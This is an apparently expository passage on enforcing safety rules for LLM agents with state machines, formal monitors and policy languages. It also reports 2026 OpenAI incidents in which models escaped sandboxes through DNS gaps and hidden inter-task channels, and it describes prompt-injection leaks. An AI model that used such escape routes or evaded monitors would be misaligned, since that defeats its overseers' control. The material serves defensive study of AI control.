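Guillotine leaves open how to recognise dangerous behaviour. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a separate component and include it in the trusted computing base. They suggest several methods, such as inspecting the model's internal activity or filtering its output. If neither the detector nor the administrators notice an attack, the model stays at the standard level.

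### Open connections at OpenAI in 2026

A model's isolation depends heavily on configuration, as events at OpenAI in 2026 show. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had slowed training after an unreleased model left its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, attributes the slowdown to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that an upcoming model might have critical cyberattack abilities.

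Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then required stronger sandboxes for model-written code and for any software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. That software can include a program that only reads the Worker's results, for example to display them to the operator, because the results may contain text that an attacker wrote. OpenAI also arranged its network controls so that compromising a single program would not be enough to reach the internet, removed vulnerable services that several workloads shared, and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that remain in force when nobody is using them. The example system avoids standing privileges by locking the Worker's credentials in every state except Run.

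On 20 September, a research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in DNS filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). DNS translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Programs inside a network also use it to find each other, so administrators can easily forget it when they block the internet. But a DNS server may pass questions it can't answer to servers outside the network. A list of a terminal's connections therefore has to include supporting services such as DNS, even though no model has a tool for them.

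OpenAI then switched from filtering the connection to removing it. In October, it described offline environments for training and testing its most capable models. It also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. Besides the escapes from virtual machines, the models found new paths to the internet and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. Two models could use such a channel between tasks to bypass the table of permitted links.

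OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) uses sandboxes as the main measure for the research stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that publication, a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The offline environment should already prevent this, so the automatic stop guards against undiscovered gaps in that environment.

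OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model jobs across the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism. The monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. When that job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all such requests until the service returns.

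The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software temporarily stores recent permissions to avoid asking Control Room every time, so it may act on a permission that no longer exists. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop. The example machine has no such delay for new commands, because the monitor checks the current state each time. But a program that the Worker has already started can keep running without further output from the model, so Halt has to stop the sandbox's programs as well as the model.

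Noticing a problem can take much longer than stopping it. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the job. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour before anyone used the 35-second stop. Automatic stops avoid the wait for staff, but even an immediate one can't retrieve data that has already left through an open connection.

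## What can be proved, and what must be assumed?

A finite state machine is small enough that a designer can prove facts about it for every possible sequence of events, including sequences an attacker chooses. In the example machine, a designer can prove that every entry to Run directly follows an approval. This follows from the table alone, because Run appears as a next state in only one cell, in the Approve row under *yes*. A machine that has just entered Run must therefore have been in Approve one step earlier and received *yes*. Only the operator can send that event, and the proof holds whatever the models write.

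### Invariants and exhaustive search

The operator also needs to know that the command in the Run state is the approved one. The designer can state this as an invariant, a statement that is true at every point in every execution: whenever the machine is in Run, the register holds the text that the operator approved.

A designer can prove an invariant by induction. The statement must be true in the start state, and every permitted transition must keep it true. It then holds after any number of events. The example machine starts in Idle, where this invariant imposes no condition. Of the 13 transitions, only *yes* enters Run, and its guard requires the *yes* to identify the command in the register. In Run the machine accepts only *result* and *stop*, and both leave Run, so no event changes the register while the machine stays there. Therefore no transition can break the invariant.

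A failed proof can expose a gap in the design. Suppose the designer wants each approved command to run at most once. Submitting a command isn't one of the nine events, and the monitor clears the register only on *result*, so the Worker could submit the same command twice before reporting. This would be serious if the command made a payment. The monitor can prevent it by clearing the register as soon as the sandbox accepts the command. The second submission then fails the guard, and the proof succeeds once the invariant also allows an empty register.

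A program can check many rules without a person first devising a proof. It begins with the start state, adds every state one transition away, and repeats this until it finds no new states. In the example it adds Plan and Halt, then Read and Approve, and finally Run. If a reachable state breaks a rule, the program can print the path that leads there. For example, if someone added a shortcut from Plan to Run for commands that seemed harmless, the program would print *task* followed by the shortcut, which is a path that runs a command without approval.

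This search takes much more computation when several machines run side by side, because the program has to consider every combination of their states. Three copies of the example machine have 6³ = 216 joint states, ten have about 60 million, and twenty have about 3.7 quadrillion. Computer scientists call this growth "state explosion". A register with 100 possible values can multiply the number of states by 100, and a register for free text has no limit on its number of possible values.

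Induction often avoids the problem. If the copies are independent, each event changes only one of them, so checking the 13 transitions of one copy proves the invariant for all ten. The free-text register causes no difficulty either, because the proof depends only on whether two texts are equal. Checking one copy is not enough when the copies share something, such as the budget in Sterling's example.

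### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor, however many states it has. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a policy. Reference monitors and firewalls belong to this class. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or what it would have done with different input. Schneider concludes that the monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

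- It judges each run separately, without comparing it to other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken it, nothing that happens later can repair the violation.
- Every run that breaks it does so after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property, a rule that can only be broken at a definite step. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in a state that allows everything, and the first file read moves it to a state with no transition for sending.

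Ordinary access control rules are safety properties, because they are violated at the moment someone performs a forbidden operation. The rule that nobody waits forever for a resource isn't a safety property. However long someone has waited, the wait could still end at the next step, so the monitor can never detect a definite violation.

A time limit turns the waiting rule into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program is stopped. In the example system, an administrator might require the operator to decide within ten minutes. The monitor can move to Halt when the time is up, but it can't make the operator decide. Basin and co-authors (2012) later refined Schneider's result by separating actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

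Removing possible runs from a system never violates a safety property, so moving to Halt is always a safe response as far as these rules are concerned. An administrator can also enforce several rules together by writing a small machine for each one and blocking any event that at least one of them rejects. But a machine that rejects every event satisfies every safety property, so the designer has to test separately whether the system can still do its work.

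### Holding actions back

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) asked what a monitor gains if it can do more than stop a program. An edit automaton can also suppress or insert actions. They required the monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy.

They found that the result depends on whether the monitor may delay actions. Suppose the program can attempt any sequence of actions, and the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before it sees the next. Then, even with the extra powers, the monitor can enforce only safety properties. If it may delay actions, it can enforce any rule that a program can check on a finite run. It holds back all actions until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them.

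In their example, a customer at a market takes apples and pays for them, in either order. The automaton lets neither action take effect until the customer has done both. If the customer takes the apples and then does something else instead of paying, the automaton issues a warning and cancels the transaction.

This method works poorly for agents, because a model usually needs the result of one tool call before it can choose the next. Ligatti and colleagues point out the same problem for interactive programs. Tether avoids it for files by letting a command read its own changes from the temporary layer before they become permanent. This doesn't work for an email to a stranger, who can't reply until the monitor releases the message.

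*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses monitors, called gates, for agents whose actions are irreversible. A gate must allow or block each tool call before it happens, and it can't undo a call it has allowed. According to the paper's main theorem, a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's states and registers are sufficient to recognise every sequence of actions that breaks it. The theorem excludes policies that no run could satisfy, and it assumes that any outside judgement the rules consult, such as whether an email contains personal data, is correct.

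One half of the proof describes how to build the gate. The gate keeps track of the actions so far and blocks any action that would break the policy. A blocked action has no outside effect, so blocking never causes a violation. The other half shows that no gate can enforce a policy that isn't a safety property. Any such policy forbids some endless run in which, at every step, the actions so far could still be the beginning of a permitted run. A transparent gate must therefore allow each step, and so it allows the entire forbidden run.

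Suppose a rule requires that every payment is eventually confirmed, and the agent proposes a payment. If the gate blocks it, the gate also interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have followed, so it isn't transparent. If the gate allows it, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come, so the gate isn't sound. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but that works only if someone can confirm a payment that hasn't happened yet. Ray proves that choosing at random or substituting a different action doesn't help the gate here.

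The designer can often replace such a rule with a similar safety property. "No payment before confirmation" is one, and the Approve state enforces a rule of this kind for commands. If the confirmation has to come after the payment, the machine can forbid every other action until it arrives. Schneider gives a similar rule for online sales, in which a seller who has received a payment may do nothing except provide the service. The seller could still do nothing at all, so the rule can't guarantee that the customer gets anything.

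### Rules about amounts and recipients

Many useful rules depend on data as well as on the order of events. Ray's main example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money. One rule caps the total it may transfer to each recipient per day, and another forbids sending anything after the user revokes access. The revocation rule needs only one extra bit of state, but the cap needs a counter for every recipient, and the number of recipients is unbounded.

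Enforcing the cap is simple. For each proposed transfer, the gate looks up the recipient's total, adds the new amount and compares the sum with the cap. Checking a set of such rules before deployment can be much harder. A designer would at least want to know whether the rules can ever block anything, because rules that never do probably contain a mistake.

Ray proves that no program can determine, for every set of rules, whether the rules can ever block anything, if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and may test whether a counter is zero. Two balances that rise with each loan and fall with each repayment would be enough. Rules with two such counters can imitate any computer program. In the proof, each instruction of a program becomes a transition, and the program's final instruction leads to the forbidden state. The rules can therefore block something exactly when the program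 eventually stops, and no program can determine in every case whether another will stop. Brand and Zafiropulo's result about unlimited queues relies on the same fact.

The gate can still enforce these rules one step at a time, and a designer may be able to analyse a particular set of them by hand. But the designer no longer has a checking tool that always gives an answer.

Ray also describes a more limited rule language for which such a tool exists. The language's counters can only go up. Each guard compares one counter, or that counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. The rules for one recipient can't refer to another recipient's counter. These restrictions put the problem in PSPACE, which means that the memory used by the checking program grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules, although its running time may grow exponentially.

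The restrictions allow the program to ignore most of the data. Suppose the cap is $5,000 and totals are in whole dollars. The program needs to distinguish only 5,002 values instead of infinitely many: the totals from 0 to 5,000, and "more than 5,000", because every total above the cap is equally forbidden. The program also needs to consider only one recipient, because all recipients have the same rules and separate counters. If any recipient's total can exceed the cap, it can also do so when there are no other recipients.

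This language forbids resetting counters, so rules can enforce a daily limit by starting a new counter for each recipient each day. A trusted clock then has to supply the date. Rules that compare two counters would bring the original problem back, because the difference between two rising counters can fall.

The example machine fits within these limits because its guard only tests whether the submitted command equals the stored text. A cap on the Planner's questions also fits, provided each task gets a new counter and the monitor never resets an old one.

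### Noninterference

Rules about what a model may learn or influence fail Schneider's first condition, because a single run can't show a violation. Suppose the Worker writes the number 7 to a public file. Whether this reveals a secret depends on whether the Worker would also have written 7 if the secret had been different. To find out, we have to compare at least two runs.

The standard rule of this kind is noninterference, from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They describe a system as a state machine in which users perform operations and see outputs. One party does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first party's actions from any sequence of actions, and running the rest from the start, never changes the outputs the second party sees.

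The example system fails this test for every pair of models. For instance, if the Reader's answers are deleted, the Planner never receives the renewal date. The machine also stays in the Read state, so the Worker never receives a command.

Any useful message causes a failure of this kind, because the Reader's answer is useful only if it can affect what the Planner sees or does. A designer who wants the models to cooperate has to accept some interference and limit it, for example with bit budgets like Trident's.

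The designer can also limit the route by which one component affects another. In the example, the Reader should be able to affect the Worker, but only through the Planner and the operator. The original definition can't express this, because it either permits the Reader to affect the Worker or forbids it entirely. *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, a 1992 report by Rushby, extends the definition to such policies, and Reid considers this the accepted extension in a summary of the report. The new test keeps an action by the Reader if later actions form a chain from it to the Worker along permitted links. Deleting the Reader's other actions must not change what the Worker sees.

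If the Planner receives the Reader's answer and finishes the task without proposing another command, no chain leads from that answer to the Worker, so the answer must not affect anything the Worker sees. If the Reader and the Worker shared a folder, the system would fail the test, because the Reader could change the Worker's files without the Planner or the operator taking part. The test does not limit what passes along a permitted route, so a system can pass even if the Planner copies an injected instruction into a proposal and the operator approves it.

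### Security relative to an agent that never obeys

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, published in November 2026, defines security for agents that must reveal some private data to do their job. One of its examples is an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Noninterference would rule out this assistant, because an outsider's email makes it reveal the calendar. The new definition instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Designers therefore don't have to write a separate policy for each task that lists what the agent may release.

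The agent is relatively secure if, whenever an injection lets an attacker distinguish two possible values of the private data, some input to the reference agent would let the attacker distinguish the same two. The injected line "send your calendar" passes this test because an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same calendar. An injected line that makes the assistant include a password reset code fails because no email could make the reference agent reveal that code.

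The main positive result concerns a monitor that revokes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never grants those tools again. With this monitor, every plan is relatively secure, provided each injection causes a single tool call and the model obeys it on a schedule that doesn't depend on the secrets. The monitor must revoke the tools immediately. If the agent reads an email and then a secret before losing its mail tool, an injected call can send the secret. If it loses the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, an injected call can still send private data that was already in the agent's memory.

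The same work supports the example machine's practice of approving exact commands. Suppose the user approves a reply, and the monitor records only that the agent may send one message. An injected instruction can use up that permission by sending private data, and the monitor then refuses the real reply. If the approval covers the exact text, the injected call succeeds only when it matches that text. An attacker who sees the content and order of messages then learns nothing new, as long as the model eventually stops obeying injections. An attacker who also sees timing can still learn a little, because if the private data happen to match the approved reply, the injected call goes through and the reply arrives one step early.

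Unlike a safety property, relative security can fail when a designer adds restrictions. Suppose the plan emails a secret to the attacker, and an injection could send the same secret by requesting a web page. The agent is relatively secure, because the injection reveals nothing that the plan doesn't already reveal. If the designer removes the mail tool, the reference agent stops revealing the secret but the injected web request still reveals it, so the agent is no longer relatively secure.

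The definition can also accept a large leak. For example, a reference agent might let an outsider guess a secret and reply only "right" or "wrong". For any two possible secrets, some guess tells them apart. An injection that sends the whole secret therefore counts as relatively secure, even though a single guess to the reference agent reveals at most one bit. The paper's stricter version excludes this case by requiring the reference agent's input to be independent of the secret.

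The theory covers leaks but not hijacking, in which an injection makes an agent do something harmful without revealing anything. It also covers only single agents whose plan is complete before they read untrusted text. The example system is outside its scope because the Planner chooses new steps after it receives the Reader's answers.

The paper proves or refutes relative security for 25 small example agents. The authors wrote the proofs, about 31,600 lines, with help from Claude models and checked them with Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean. They compared each definition and theorem in the paper with its Isabelle version themselves, because Isabelle can't check whether a definition matches what people mean by security.

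### What the proofs take for granted

Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on Goguen and Meseguer's paper, divides securing a system into four stages: determining what security people need, expressing it as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and verifying that the system meets the requirement. A proof is part of the last stage, and it applies to a running system only if the earlier stages were correct and the system behaves as the model describes. Applying a proof to the systems in this section requires four assumptions.

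The first assumption is complete mediation. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the designer has found every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. The DNS gap at OpenAI was one such route. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* requires the monitor to control incoming text as well as outgoing calls, because its theorem depends on withdrawing tools before the model sees anything untrusted. An agent breaks this assumption if it brings back text from an earlier session's memory or uses a web browser the monitor doesn't control.

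The tool descriptions also have to be correct. A proof treats a tool call as an event with a name and some arguments, and relies on the tool's description to specify what the call does. If a calendar tool is described as adding an appointment, but it also emails an invitation to every guest, the machine could allow a message that its rules forbid. Even displaying a reply to the user can leak data if the display loads an image from an attacker's server and the image's address contains private text.

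A third assumption is that the running code matches the model. Trident's proofs, for example, cover a formal model but only parts of the running code. Differences between the two can be easy to miss. The example table handles one event at a time, but a carelessly written program might process a *stop* and a *yes* simultaneously and start a command after the operator has halted the system. A designer can reduce this risk by keeping the table in a file that both the checking program and the monitor read. Both then use the same transitions, and the designer only has to verify the code that carries them out.

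Finally, the policy has to match what its author intended. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, identifies this as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated English into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Many of the wrong translations were still grammatically valid, so a checking program would have accepted them and could have proved that a system obeyed the wrong rule. The review's main search for studies ended in May 2026, so current models may do better.

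No proof can fully close this gap, because the intention exists only in people's heads or in ordinary language. Schneider recommends deriving consequences from the formal rule, running it on concrete scenarios, and looking for results that conflict with the original requirement. For the example machine, the designer could show the operator a list of short runs that the table permits and ask whether any should be impossible. An operator who saw a run in which the same approved payment goes out twice would probably object, even if they had never thought to ask for a rule against it.

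## Who writes the machine, and can it fit open-ended work?

The designer of the example machine had to know what the work involved before defining its six states. That is easy for a fixed procedure such as a refund, where an identity check, a proposal and an approval always come in the same order. In other tasks, the next step depends on what the agent reads. If the operator asks the system to do whatever a supplier's letter requests, the letter might call for a payment, a signature or nothing at all, so nobody can list the right steps in advance.

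The example machine can handle the letter anyway, because its states are general stages such as Plan and Run, and the operator judges each command. Reviewing every command takes the operator's time. To let some commands run without approval, the system needs rules that separate acceptable commands from the rest, and those rules depend on the work. People can write them, a model can derive them from a written policy, or a model can write a new plan for each task within fixed limits.

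### Rules written by hand

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of agents. 61% gave no rules for the agent's behaviour, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe". The few with checkable rules each tested agents built for a single field, with a limited set of tools.

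They then examined three benchmarks, including one for customer service and one for medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 74% of the requirements, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, such as refusing to cancel a reservation if the customer has already flown part of it. The requirements that code could not enforce include using common sense and not inventing facts. When the enforceable rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Moving the rules into code eliminated these violations, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more, possibly because an agent can learn from a refusal what went wrong and try something else.

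Enforcing rules about the sequence of calls takes more than checking a single call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which has a small language for such rules. For example, a developer can require that an identity check succeed before any order lookup and that the order belong to the identified customer.

Agent-C checks each tool call while the model generates it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C discards it and makes the model generate another from the same point. This requires access to the model's scores for each token, so with models on a provider's servers, Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt instead. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42% of retail tasks when Agent-C could go back to an earlier point, and 37% when it had to resend the prompt.

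The Z3 solver checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy every rule. A rule that the agent must close each file it opens never blocks opening a file, because the agent could still close it later. If the agent tries to finish with a file open, Agent-C marks the session as ending in an error. Agent-C can detect that the file is still open but can't make the model close it, which agrees with Ray's result about rules that require a later action.

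| Model | Benchmark | Runs that followed the rules, without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7%, 100% | 25.5%, 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0%, 100% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0%, 100% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3%, 100% | 38.0%, 42.8% |

As with Concordat, the perfect scores follow from the design. The completion figures are more informative, and they show smaller gains for the stronger models. On 17 hostile retail tasks, such as one in which a customer demands a refund to a different account, Sonnet 4.5 complied in 29% of cases without Agent-C and in none with it. The checks also lengthened the average ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

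Kamath and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the retail rules from the English policy. Qwen3-8B got exactly the same scores with these rules as with the handwritten ones. But Claude had added extra checks, so equal scores on one benchmark don't establish that the two sets of rules mean the same thing.

### From a written policy to Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, June 2026) automates this step. Its pipeline turns an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and any policy documents into rules in Cedar, Amazon Web Services' open-source language for access rules. An ordinary program then applies the rules to each tool call.

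Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules, and two critics check them. The hard critic is ordinary software that looks for syntax errors, references to tools or fields that don't exist, contradictions, and rules that can never have any effect. The soft critic calls Gemini 2.5 Flash twice to judge whether the rules match the original text. Gemini 3 Pro then revises the rules to address the critics' objections.

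The test used a policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. Hong and colleagues wrote the policy with a model's help and hand-coded 23 of its rules. Mondl and colleagues report that their pipeline covers more of the policy, but give no total. As evidence, they replayed recorded agent runs and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked. The rules would have blocked 30% to 58% of runs on ordinary tasks, depending on the agent's tools, and 94% to 100% of runs in which the agent tried to change a medical record.

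These figures are weak evidence about whether the rules are right. In one set of recordings, the agent had already obeyed all the hand-coded rules, and Cedar still blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs that tried to change a record. Some of those runs may have broken other parts of the policy. But a single rule that forbade all changes would have blocked all 86, and the test didn't measure how much useful work the agent could still do. The two rules that fired most often both require the user to confirm a change. Because the runs were recordings, the agent couldn't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, as a working agent could.

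The published rules contain several guesses that the hard critic couldn't have caught. The policy limits the agent to retrieving only what it needs and gives no number, but the rules set a limit of 50 results per query. Another rule requires the user to confirm a review of the patient's allergies before the agent prescribes a drug. The software counts the review as confirmed if an earlier message from the user contains a word such as "allergy", "checked" or "none", so "I haven't checked" could count as confirmation.

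Cedar also keeps no memory between requests. Separate code has to work out what happened earlier, such as whether the user confirmed, and pass the answer to Cedar as a true-or-false value. Cedar's checks don't cover that code. The base rule permits every action that no other rule forbids, so if the pipeline overlooks a requirement, Cedar allows the actions that requirement would have blocked. The example machine instead refuses any transition that was overlooked.

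### Does the rule mean what the policy meant?

Rules can pass a hard critic and still have the wrong meaning, as can mathematical statements that a model translates into Lean. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 87.2% of one agent's translations passed Lean's checks, but only 57.7% had the right meaning. Showing the agent Lean's error messages helped more translations pass, but nearly half of the additional ones had the wrong meaning. A hard critic carries the same risk, since a model can satisfy it without getting closer to the original text. Newer models seem to make fewer translation errors. A review of 54 rejected translations from two recent models attributed only 4 to the translator and most of the others to the judging model.

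Dantas and colleagues found no study of agents' policies with an error rate below 10% in open-ended fields. Asking a policy's author to clarify ambiguous passages reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

Developers can check whether a formal rule has changed the meaning of the original text by translating the rule back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) turns a text into a formal rule, turns the rule back into text, and formalises that text again. A solver then tests whether the two formal rules are equivalent. Rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. The test can still miss an error that the model makes the same way each time. If the model treats "refunds over $50 need approval" as including a refund of exactly $50, both formal rules may have the same mistake.

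*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks separately whether every requirement has a rule and whether every rule is based on a requirement. Its pipeline numbers the requirements so that a missing one is easy to find. A model that hasn't seen the original describes each rule in English, so it can't copy the intended meaning. The pipeline also compares the rules' decisions with those of a judging model, but agreement shows only that the rules match that model's reading of the policy.

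### ActGov

ActGov, which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, also has a model write the rules, but limits what the rules can refer to. It describes each proposed tool call with a set of records, each with a short list of possible values. One record shows whether the call sends something out, and another shows whether the agent has already read sensitive data. Code fills in every record except the few that require a model to read text.

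GPT-5.5 proposed rules based on tool descriptions, harmless tasks and earlier attacks. After each round, Z3 looked for a counterexample to a list of security requirements, which ActGov calls assertions:

∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ Rules(r, v) ∧ ¬Assertion(r, v).

Z3 searches for a legal set of record values r for which the rules give a verdict v that violates an assertion. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. If none exists, the assertion holds for every legal combination of record values. An administrator reviews the finished rules, which then stay fixed while the agent runs.

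ActGov describes itself as a finite state machine, but it is better described as a finite table of decisions with an unlimited memory. Its own description would be accurate if the monitor could compute the next records from the current ones and the latest event. This works for recording whether a bank transfer has already gone through, which takes one bit that changes once and never changes back. But to determine whether a web address came from a trusted earlier result, the monitor needs the addresses in those results, and their number can keep growing.

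Z3 checks one decision at a time, not sequences of calls. A rule such as "no second transfer" therefore depends on the code that searches the history and sets the record, and the proof assumes that code is correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to find the target of an action in outside data. The table shows results for agents running on DeepSeek-v4-pro, with task completion measured without an attack.

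| Defence | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks successful | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0% |
| Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% | 81.6% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 20.4% | 0% |

ActGov had an advantage on AgentDyn because its rules came from half of the benchmark's attack cases and the test used the other half. Each case paired a user task with an attack, so the same task could appear in both halves. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, task completion fell from 60% to 10%. When they applied the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo, it fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. No attack succeeded in either case. Only 8 of the 19 published rules were active on both benchmarks, and some are specific, such as one that stops the agent from checking a bank balance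 after a payment unless the task calls for it.

The quality of the rules also depended on the model that wrote them. Without human review, and with five rounds instead of ten, rules from three models let the agent complete between 28% and 53% of AgentDyn tasks. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded against any of the three sets of rules, so testing them only against attacks would have shown almost no difference between them.

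### Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rules for a field of work fixed and has a model write a new plan for each request. The plan is a small state machine whose transitions are tool calls, with guards that depend on earlier results. It can include ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations or refunds.

Before the agent calls any tool, a program verifier called Dafny checks that each call in the plan meets its tool's requirements, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path through it follows the rules. Suppose an airline's rules require checking that the customer hasn't flown yet before cancelling a reservation, but a plan looks up the reservation, checks only its age and cancels it. Dafny finds the path that lacks the required check, and the model has to repair the plan. Because the whole plan exists in advance, Dafny can also check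 that it includes a required later step, such as reading a file back after writing to it, which a monitor that checks one call at a time can't do.

The agent may still depart from the plan, so a monitor checks every call against the rules. When the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the agent which steps remain. In guided mode, which He and colleagues used for their tests, the agent may take any step that obeys the rules, while strict mode allows only steps in the plan. If a customer asks to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode can block the harmless lookup because it isn't in the cancellation plan.

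He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models, and it broke none of the formal rules. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6. Toolathlon is a set of long tasks involving files, documents and command lines.

| Benchmark | Completed without enforcement | Completed without enforcement and without a violation | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
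| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Much of the improvement in customer service comes from guidance, because the sub-plans contain the correct procedure and the agent no longer has to work it out. Without a plan, Opus made the necessary change in only 57% of the retail tasks that required one, and it often passed the customer to a human after finding all the information it needed. With a plan, it always made the change.

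Guidance alone didn't keep the agents within the rules. With the monitor switched off, GPT-5.4-mini followed all the rules in 80% of the airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 58%. With the monitor on, both followed all the rules in every task.

Soteria did less well on Toolathlon. Opus and Claude Haiku 4.5 both completed fewer tasks with it than without enforcement, though more of the completed tasks obeyed the rules. Soteria's advantage over simpler monitors can also be small. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec, an earlier monitor that uses fixed rules, completed 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error. With Opus, Soteria raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80 because it makes a new plan after each customer message.

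People still write much of this system. A model drafted the rules, and He and colleagues checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. While reviewing the results, they corrected some rules and added missing ones. The perfect record therefore applies to the final rules and doesn't show that they capture the whole policy.

### Which work suits a narrow machine?

Hong and colleagues argue that a company needs to know which actions it can rule out, not how its agent usually behaves. A better model isn't enough, because replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 only reduced the share of customer-service runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. That is still far too high if one wrong transaction can cause serious damage. They also dispute that rules make agents less useful, and the airline and retail results for Agent-C and Soteria mostly support their view. Airline and retail customer service has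 written procedures, few tools and thousands of similar requests, so the benefits of rules soon outweigh the few hours spent writing them.

Zhang and colleagues object that fixed plans and rules either block sensible changes of course or stop working when a task takes an unexpected turn. Mondl and colleagues warn that if rules get in the way too often, developers may switch them off entirely. The evidence against fixed plans and rules comes from tasks where outside text should determine the next step, such as handling email or following instructions on a web page. CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks and few of the email and office tasks in Trident's tests, and ActGov's rules failed to transfer between benchmarks.

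In these tests, ill-fitting rules mostly blocked too much. Permitting too much is harder to measure, because an agent can finish every task while holding unneeded permissions that nobody has tried to exploit yet. By default, ActGov refuses any action outside the task's permissions, so an unfamiliar task causes refusals. A Cedar policy that permits everything by default would let an agent use a newly added tool freely until someone wrote a rule for it. Broad tools, such as one that runs any script, give an agent too much freedom under either default.

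Many open-ended tasks consist of routine parts in an unpredictable order. A company doesn't know in advance whether a supplier will ask for a payment or a signature, but it probably has a procedure for each. Soteria's sub-plans and Trident's templates suit such work, because people can check each procedure beforehand and leave only the choice between them to a model. Finding a fault in an unfamiliar program has fewer routine parts. A state machine for that work can still control which files the agent changes, which hosts it contacts and when a person must approve a command, but it can't determine which change to the program is correct.

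## How can a transition be bypassed?

A transition table works only if a program applies it correctly. The most direct bypass is a route that doesn't pass through the monitor, like the open connections in OpenAI's 2026 incidents. In the cases below, the request reaches the monitor, but the monitor lets it through because the designer assumed something false.

### Code that accepts a forbidden event

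An exhaustive search of the table can find errors in the design, but not cases where the running program departs from the table and accepts an event it should refuse. Researchers have studied this error closely in the protocols that protect internet connections.

One of these is TLS, which encrypts web traffic. Before a browser and a server exchange data, they perform a handshake, a sequence of messages in which the server proves its identity and both sides agree on encryption keys. The correct sequence depends on the options they choose. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *A Messy State of the Union*, tested eight TLS libraries with incorrect sequences and found serious flaws in six.

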